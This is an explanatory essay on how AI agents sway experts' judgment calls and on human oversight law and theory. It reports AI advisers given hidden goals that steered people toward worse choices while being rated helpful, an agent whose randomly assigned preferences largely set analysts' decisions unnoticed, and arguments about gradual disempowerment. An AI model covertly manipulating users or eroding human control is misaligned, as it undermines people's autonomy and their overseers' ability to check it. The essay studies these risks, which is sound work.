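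## Analysts who adopted an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

Data analysis often involves judgement calls with no right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make the decisions that matter when they do this work with an AI agent. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 analysts to evaluate a programme with Claude Code, which took about an hour. The analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had.

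The programme was an advisory service for members of Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had chosen to pay for it. The board wanted to know whether to expand the service or close it, and its condition for expanding was a rise in farm productivity of about 3% to 4%. Each analyst had to make four decisions about method, with two defensible options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
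| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | How much enrolled farms changed over time, compared with other farms | Enrolled and other farms side by side, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

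For each decision and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

The first decision, how to measure productivity, shows how much could depend on a coin toss. Suppose a farm grows 8 tonnes of grain per hectare and spends €800 per hectare. With advice, it grows 8.48 tonnes and spends €840. Its yield per hectare has risen by 6%, which is enough for the board to expand the service, but its yield per euro has risen by only about 1%, which is not enough. The board had not defined productivity, so neither measure was wrong. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*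 (2026), a Chinese news report, each of the four decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points.

### How often the analysts followed the coin

On the four decisions about method, participants chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%.

The 86% includes people who would have picked that option anyway. People chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is a better measure of the agent's influence. By this estimate, at least seven in ten decisions would have been different if the agent had been randomly assigned the opposite preference.

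In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, so it often did not have to change anyone's mind. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. The agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed with them. The switching figures probably rest on a few dozen decisions, since participants seldom took a side first.

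The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, an estimated 17 points. If the agent had no influence at this stage, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069), so the effect is uncertain. The smaller effect is only slightly reassuring, because the earlier decisions had already shaped the estimate by then. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences on the four decisions to predict whether each participant would recommend expanding or closing the service. These predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

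### How the analysts explained their choices

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. But when they had to justify them, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick adds that no participant suspected that the agent's views were assigned, and that those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

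People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses and asked people to estimate what the houses were worth. The listing prices influenced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the features of the house and their professional judgement.

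The trial therefore casts doubt on the common safeguard of asking people to disclose how they used AI. The data scientist Stephen Turner points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) that people's reports of their reliance on AI do not fully capture its influence. A participant who wrote that the agent did the coding and she made the decisions might have sincerely believed it, even if the agent had influenced those decisions.

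### How far the results go

Fifty people is a small sample, but the effect on the four decisions was too large for chance to be a plausible explanation. The sample size matters more for the final recommendation, where a larger trial might have found a clear effect or none. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration gives researchers more room to choose a method that makes their results look better, but a simple count of how often people agreed with the agent involves few such choices.

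It is less clear how well the results apply to ordinary work. The trial used a single task with invented data. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, whereas an agronomist might have had firm opinions about how to measure a farm's productivity. Nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis. The trial also did not compare the agent with a human adviser, who might have been just as persuasive.

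The biggest limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side. Claude Code normally has no such instructions and might present the options more evenly. But it has preferences of its own. Without an assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

The agent also seems to have improved the work. Another 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, 55% of their analyses (6 of 11) had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% (3 of 50) of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because the 11 selected themselves, they may have been less skilled or less motivated, but the difference in quality is large. A board choosing between the two groups would have good reason to prefer the analysts who used the agent, even though its randomly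 assigned preferences largely determined their decisions.

### Why a reviewer would not catch this

No evidence contradicted the agent's suggestions, so the participants' choices were not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues use the term. If an analyst chose yield per hectare because the agent suggested it, her code could still be correct, her estimate accurate and her reasons sound. If she had rejected the suggestion, she would only have picked another defensible option, whereas the testers who approved dangerous commands should have refused them.

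The formula for a checker's value does not apply either, because it depends on the system's error rate, and a second analyst looking for mistakes would have found none in these choices.

The trial's closest equivalent to an ordinary error was a recommendation that contradicted the participant's own estimate, such as to expand the service after finding that it fell short of the threshold. The agent's preference raised the rate of these contradictions by an estimated 23 points, but this result was also statistically uncertain (p = 0.11).

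Research experience, education, self-rated skill and attitudes to AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, perhaps because its choices were defensible and gave experts no error to notice. Expertise does seem to help when an answer can be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and completed less of the test as a result.

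### Persuasion and deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". Analysts who were persuaded adopted a view because they had weighed the reasons for it, so a bad argument would not have worked on them. It might have worked just as well on analysts who went along because of who suggested the view. The agent in the trial made the best honest case for each option, so both groups would have acted alike.

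Some of the evidence suggests deference. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The repeated arguments fit either explanation, because people who defer also need something to write when asked for their reasons.

An analyst normally keeps control of her decision when a good argument persuades her. If she changes her mind because a colleague reminds her that farmers have to pay for fertiliser, she is responding to a reason, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory requires. But in the trial, a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Like a juror who hears only the prosecution, an analyst can weigh every argument carefully and still choose the agent's option because she never heard the case for the alternative.

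The participants could have asked for the other side at any time, so they still had control but did not use it. The cooperative's board was in a weaker position. It wanted an independent judgement, but it could not have learned from a typical participant's report that the recommendation depended on a definition the analyst had barely considered.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The first idea looks more promising, because most participants who had a view gave it up when the agent disagreed, and deciding first did not help the doctors who listened to heart sounds. Turner would instruct the agent to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives might change the conclusions. That would take little effort here, since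 four decisions with two options each give 16 combinations. An agent could run all of them and report how many reach the board's threshold, and the board could then choose its own definition of productivity.

### Teachers who left a harsh mark unchanged

Researchers can measure deference separately from persuasion by keeping the advice the same and changing only its supposed source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers told some that a fellow teacher had given the mark and others that an AI had.

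Silicon Canals reports that a student with four of five answers right deserved an 8 and a student with one right deserved a 2. The suggested mark was 5 for both, which was too low for the first student and too high for the second.

Teachers were significantly less likely to correct the harsh mark when they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Believing it came from an AI also increased the average gap between their revised marks and the fair mark by 22%. They corrected the generous mark about equally often whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague.

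The teachers, unlike the analysts, showed ordinary automation bias, because the mark was wrong and they had the student's answers and the qualifications to grade them. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people assume a strict AI is competent but do not assume the same of a lenient one. If so, an experiment that averaged harsh and lenient errors could miss much of the effect. That may be one reason Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert.

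Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. These traits could not be assigned at random, so the pattern does not establish that a postgraduate degree makes anyone more deferential. But it suggests that a school could not solve the problem by having its keenest AI users check the marks.

### When many analysts use the same agent

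An AI agent shared by many analysts is likely to push them all the same way, whereas the preferences of different advisers would partly cancel out. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Only 20% used coding agents regularly, but 86% of those used Claude Code. Among economists, 39% used coding agents. The respondents had volunteered for a study that offered access to Claude, so the true figures for the profession may be lower.

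Researchers often treat agreement between separate teams as a sign that a result is reliable. If five teams work unaided on a choice that splits analysts evenly, the chance that all five choose the same option is about 6%. If they all use an agent with the same preference, and each team follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 47%. A reader who did not know about the agent might take their agreement as confirmation, although it came mostly from the agent's preference. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry in particular about research on whether AI is safe, because a model's preferences could influence the evidence about models like it.

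Using several agents might help. Alizadeh (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, compared two coding agents on a social science question. With default settings, one estimated about 55 statistical models per run on average and the other about 18. About 4% of the first agent's models and 16% of the second's gave a significant positive result. A team that tried both would at least have discovered that the choice of agent could matter.

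*Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that researchers can replay an agent's choices if they keep the model, tools and settings fixed, which they cannot do with a human analyst. For example, an agent might look at data on teenagers and adults, then choose to test the group with the more striking result. If it tests that result on the same data, the usual measure of statistical significance is no longer valid. Researchers could rerun the agent on varied data to find out how often this happens. The replay would not include any changes that a person made after seeing the results.

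### Why users' ratings are a poor warning

The analysts had little reason to complain about an agent that saved them time and gave them good arguments, but people may also be satisfied with bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful.

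Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem, which they call disempowerment potential, in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. In some, the assistant gave definitive moral verdicts on other people in the user's life or wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were considerably more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

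Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment. A high rating can have an innocent explanation, since someone who struggles to write a difficult message may simply be glad to have a good one. The study measured only potential, so it does not establish that these users became less able to decide for themselves. Even so, training models on these ratings could create a feedback loop like the one Mitchell and colleagues describe for tired reviewers. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time, but that trend is not enough to determine whether training on ratings was the cause.

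## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

An organisation can't rely on complaints to learn that its checks have failed if users are satisfied with misleading advice. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, instead makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products. The loan officer's software would count as high-risk if the applicant was borrowing as an individual. The Act doesn't cover military systems, including those that produce target lists.

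### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the risks of misuse that the company could reasonably foresee. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

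1. Understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions.
2. Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the article calls automation bias.
3. Interpret its output correctly.
4. Decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

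These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system may not need all five. An inspector could easily test a stop button, but the duty to enable understanding is harder to check because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, it leaves a lot of room for interpretation. They also note that the list covers a system's output but doesn't mention its input. That is a serious omission, because the fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare scores was in the input, and access to the original records helped workers compensate for it.

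Article 14 concerns overseers' abilities and does not require anyone to measure their performance. A bank could still argue that its staff had all five abilities even if they had missed every mistaken refusal for a year.

### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard it will be to enforce the requirement that overseers be enabled to "remain aware" of this bias. A regulator can't easily establish whether an overseer is aware of a tendency, and a software company might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen.

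Skitka's simulator experiments suggest that a warning about automation bias would achieve little. Real training might help people question bad advice, but it probably wouldn't help them notice a problem that the system doesn't flag.

### How the duties divide

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work.

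In the loan officer's case, the software company would have to make clear that the system may be unreliable for people with irregular incomes, and the bank would have to give her the authority to act on that information. But Article 26 sets no limit on her caseload and leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. A court might interpret "necessary support" to include enough time to read each file, or it might require only technical help, such as a helpdesk.

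*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division for concentrating on providers when the context in which people work also causes automation bias. In the Polish job centres, for example, no software company could have reduced the advisers' caseloads or stopped their managers from discouraging overrides.

### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

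Having two people confirm a match separately is better than having them look at a screen together, but their mistakes will still overlap. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 40% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm the same 16%. But if half the false matches are close lookalikes, which each reviewer confirms 70% of the time, and the other half are easy cases, which each confirms 10% of the time, each reviewer still confirms 40% overall, but both now confirm the same 25%.

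The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if requiring two checks counts as disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the second check in cases where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### The start date has moved to December 2027

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for systems such as credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set new dates, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

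| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

Under the rule in the last row, these duties may never apply to a scoring system that a bank starts using in November 2027 if the bank never significantly changes its design.

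The same regulation weakened a more general duty already in force. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even these decisions require safeguards, which generally include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

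In *Case C‑634/21* (December 2023), the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole in the word "solely", which seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions.

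The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

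According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), this conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. German courts have since differed over what a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reports that the regional court in Bayreuth presumed the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000, while the regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of decisive influence enough. In *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv expected a new German law on scoring to apply from November 2026.

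The court's test measures how much influence the score has, not automation bias. If a score is very accurate, even careful bank staff will refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The ruling still helps the applicant, because she can demand an explanation whether or not anyone at the bank was careless.

The test could also give an organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 a reason to make its staff disagree with the software more often. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no decisions and staff reverse ten at random. On average, they will correct 0.5 mistakes and add 9.5, raising the total from 5 to 14.

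### Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks laws of this kind rest on the false assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Hardly any cited evidence that people can do what the policies require.

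Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They often follow wrong advice and override good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. The usual remedies don't reliably help. Explanations, for example, can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

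He also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that it would have been the same without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it raises the worries about accuracy and due process that the court was trying to avoid.

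Oversight policies shift blame to the person closest to the decision. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even the EU's two-person rule could not have made such a system reliable. If two reviewers confirmed every true match and only a quarter of the false ones, they would confirm 4 true matches and 24 false ones out of every 100 the system produced.

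Green's argument about blame is convincing and also fits the Uber crash, but his claim about people's abilities is too broad. He acknowledges that the Allegheny County workers corrected many errors, and that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions even if they are bad at choosing when to reject it. An override can also look like a mistake only because the researcher judged it by the outcome the software predicts. A judge may have other legitimate reasons to detain someone, although these would not excuse treating Black and white defendants differently.

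Two later rulings have also partly answered his objection to Article 22. He feared that a rubber stamp would be enough to escape it, but in SCHUFA and the Amsterdam case against Uber, the courts looked at what actually determined the outcome.

### Making institutions justify the system first

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. His proposal would forbid some uses, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He does not want software to make the decisions without people.

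| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency would also need evidence that the combination works. Researchers would test it first with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would keep monitoring after launch, for example by checking whether overrides favour one racial group. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green bases this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance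 technology.

This puts the burden of proof in the right place. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not require a trial beforehand to test whether people can provide it. The European Commission must publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 and could recommend such trials in them.

However, Green offers little evidence that his proposal works, and he admits that involving the public is still a challenge. The Dutch benefits scandal gives a reason to doubt the proposal. Politicians had pushed for tougher action against fraud, so an elected body might well have approved the risk model. The tax authority also gave its regulator false information about how it used nationality, so written justifications would have helped only if someone had been able to check them.

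### Conditions under which oversight can work

Sterz and colleagues accept much of Green's evidence but think it is too early to give up on human oversight. In their account, an effective overseer needs causal power, knowledge of the situation (which they call epistemic access), self-control and fitting intentions. They consider someone who meets the first three conditions morally responsible, so they define an effective overseer as a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An employer that withholds the power or knowledge an overseer needs can't fairly blame her for the result.

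The evidence for each condition comes from different places, and its quality varies:

- **Causal power.** The contrast between the Allegheny County call workers and the Dutch officials is only weak evidence, but a person with no power to change an outcome obviously can't improve it.
- **Knowledge.** In the experiment on emissions figures, people missed most of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Sterz and colleagues also cite research in which people who had met a system's errors in training became better at spotting them later.
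- **Self-control.** This includes the ability to keep paying attention. Participants in the 1993 simulator experiment caught failures very well when monitoring was their only task, which is fairly direct evidence.
- **Fitting intentions.** The European Commission's study of hiring and lending suggests that professionals often put their company's interests first. Article 14 has no real equivalent to this condition.

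The last condition is hard to write into law, but an employer can avoid giving someone conflicting jobs. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the software's ranking. Correcting the unfairness may require her to invite people who don't look like the best candidates. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a more motivating and satisfying job could encourage better intentions. The idea came from design workshops, which cannot show that satisfied overseers catch more errors.

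Nobody has tested the four conditions together, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. The doctors who listened to heart sounds were free to reject the AI's advice, had the recordings and presumably wanted to be right, but in many cases they still followed the AI, which was always wrong. A defender of the conditions could reply that the doctors lacked knowledge because the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate. That may be true, but if every failure counts as a lack of knowledge, the conditions can't predict when oversight will fail.

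A more practical suggestion in the same paper is to choose which cases people see. In one method, the software produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software uses it, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this was more accurate than letting people choose from every possible answer. However, nobody reviews the cases in which the software is confident and wrong.

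### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An organisation can test directly whether its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused only a small share of dangerous commands. The company could not have learned how small that share was from a year of ordinary approval records, so the test is good evidence that planting mistakes can expose weak oversight.

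It takes many planted errors to judge one person, though. Suppose the loan officer reviews 40 files a day and the bank plants an error in one file out of 50. She will see 16 planted errors in four weeks. If she catches six, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. If 20 officers together catch 120 of 320, the plausible range for the group is about 32% to 43%. The method is therefore much better for judging how the bank has organised its reviews than for ranking its staff, which might also make it less objectionable as surveillance.

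The bank would also have to count how many correct proposals the officers overturn and remove each planted error before it affected a real applicant. In child protection, planting a false score could be too dangerous even if it were quickly removed.

Planted errors might improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. In the 1993 experiment, people caught more failures when the system's reliability kept changing, and occasional planted errors would make a reliable system seem less steady. This is only an inference, because none of these experiments compared reviewers who knew to expect planted errors with reviewers who didn't. Planted errors also can't cover mistakes that nobody has thought of, or choices like those in the farming trial, where every option was defensible.

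### Auditing outcomes instead of single decisions

Some failures cannot be seen in any single case. A Dutch official who examined one family's file could not have seen that the model selected foreign nationals too often, but an auditor with thousands of files could. There is good evidence, including De-Arteaga and colleagues' work on Allegheny County and the silent trial of Google's mammography system, that studying many cases at once can reveal hidden problems.

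There is much less evidence that audits lead organisations to fix the problems found. Audits are also slow, and a family that lost its childcare benefit in March gains little from a report in December. The AI Act does make audits easier by requiring deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but that minimum is too short for many outcomes, such as loan defaults, which may take years to occur.

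In lending, longer records also can't show whether the people a bank refused would have repaid. If the software is too harsh on applicants with irregular incomes, its refusals produce no evidence of the mistake. The bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and track whether they repay. Some would default, and the bank would have to accept those losses to find out whether its software and its loan officers are right.

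## The argument that whole institutions can slip from human control

The wider version of the cog argument is about institutions that no person or group steers, even though each employee does a defined job and the software meets its targets. A bank can test its lending rules by approving a random sample of risky applicants, and somebody there can change the rules if they don't work. Nobody in these institutions can do the same for the whole. Better checks on individual decisions would not solve this problem, because a reviewer can catch every error and still serve a goal that nobody would choose.

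### Arendt on cogs

The political theorist Hannah Arendt attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised transports to the Nazi death camps. In her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she accepts that calling officials cogs describes bureaucracies fairly well. An office has to keep running when someone leaves, so each person in it must be expendable. She calls bureaucracy "the rule of nobody" and thinks it may be the cruellest form of government for that reason.

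In her view, this description helps us judge whether a political system is good or bad, but a court asks whether this particular person committed a crime. If the defendant answers that he was a mere cog and that anyone in his place would have done the same, the court asks why he became a cog or continued to be one. The system matters only as a circumstance, like a defendant's poverty, which a judge may take into account without treating it as an excuse.

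In Arendt's view, a replaceable official is responsible for what he did even if the outcome didn't depend on his judgement, which is the kind of control the cog argument is about. An organisation therefore can't show that its staff control outcomes just by pointing out that they are accountable.

Arendt's view also doesn't justify blaming whoever is nearest. A defendant who wants to shift responsibility has to name other people, who may then become defendants too. In the Uber case, Vasquez would have had to name the managers who took the second employee out of the car. Arendt objects to blaming everyone in general, because "where all are guilty, no one is". A minister who blamed "the algorithm" for a benefits scandal would also be avoiding naming anyone.

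Arendt was writing about mass murder under a totalitarian government, and a tax official who enforced a harsh rule about signatures did nothing comparable. Her solution is also hard to apply to ordinary offices. She thought that under the Nazis only people who withdrew from public life could avoid being implicated, but a benefits office can replace an official who resigns. Her claim that "there is no such thing as obedience in political and moral matters", discussed in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014), is more relevant here. She meant that adults who obey a government are really supporting it, and that it cannot function if enough of them stop. A government that replaces them with software no longer depends on their support for that work.

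### Danaher's threat of algocracy

An official in an old-fashioned bureaucracy could at least explain the rule she was applying. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) considers what happens when public decisions improve but people can no longer explain them. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He doesn't mean that computers seize power, and he intends the word to be neutral. His argument has three steps:

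1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to understand and take part in how they are made.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where workers can't find goods without the software. Everyone can understand that the system is meant to use shelf space efficiently, but no person could keep track of the details. He worries that tax offices and courts could end up the same way.

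One objection is that citizens need to know only a program's general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders. Danaher replies that a state that coerces people must let them examine the factors it uses. The Dutch benefits scandal supports him, because parents could have known that the authority was looking for fraud without knowing that it considered their nationality.

He doesn't recommend giving up the algorithms. They may find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. But he doubts that people can keep these benefits and still take part in decisions. Human review doesn't help if nobody can interpret the system, and if only experts can, the public has to defer to them. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might make things worse. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage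 because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen might similarly get the best results from her assistant by not thinking for herself.

The first step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. People already live under tax rules and safety standards that few of them understand. Danaher admits this but considers it a compromise that we should overcome if we can. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to him, holds that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by causing violations of people's rights. On this view, the woman whose loan application failed was wronged because she could not effectively challenge her SCHUFA score. Clear reasons and a working appeal could put that right even if she never understood the whole model.

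The reply is convincing for decisions about one person but less so for a national budget, because people influence a budget by arguing and voting, and they can't argue sensibly about a plan nobody can follow.

### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Danaher's citizens no longer understand their government, but it still needs their taxes and their cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this source of influence too. Their argument has six premises:

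1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some harmful behaviour, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
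5. The systems affect each other, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If they all drift away from human interests, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, and might not survive.

The argument relies heavily on the second premise. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so businesses need people as customers and workers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to follow the law voluntarily. Cultures have also depended on people. A destructive ideology tends to disappear when the community that holds it fails, but AI systems could keep spreading one after it had ruined its human followers.

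To support the third premise, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might also be less responsive to its citizens.

Failures in the economy could spread to politics. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but the government would no longer depend on the people it supports for tax revenue. AI companies could also use their profits to influence the government and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

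All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. People might also get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present one simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say in decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

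The last premise is far more speculative than the others, since a society could remain in the comfortable first condition. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption because AI companies need chips, electricity and investors, and mass unemployment could cause enough political and economic turmoil to disrupt the supply of all three.

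### What is new compared with markets and bureaucracies?

Markets and bureaucracies were hard to steer long before computers. Nobody decides the price of coffee, for example. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such systems have often done terrible things, but they think the systems might stop depending on people, which would be new.

History only partly supports this argument. Being needed has not always protected people. Slave economies depended on enslaved people's labour and used violence to get it. People can also have influence when the economy doesn't need their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found any.

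Voting and legal rights therefore seem to protect people more than the argument implies. The Dutch state did not depend on the parents it had accused of fraud, but after years of harm, a parliamentary inquiry still led to compensation for many of them.

However, rights need someone to enforce them. A government that wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers and police officers to comply, and some of them may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated forces would weaken this check. This is their most convincing point, because the other protections rely on the same check. It could weaken well before full automation. For example, a targeting cell that uses Maven already has about a hundredth as many people in a position to object as one without it.

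### Can people keep control by setting goals?

People have long been moving away from the controls of machines. At first they operated the machines directly, then they supervised them, and now some mines and dairy farms need hardly any workers. If this continues, machines may also take over maintenance and design, which would leave people outside every control loop. This change has resulted from many separate business decisions, and no electorate approved it.

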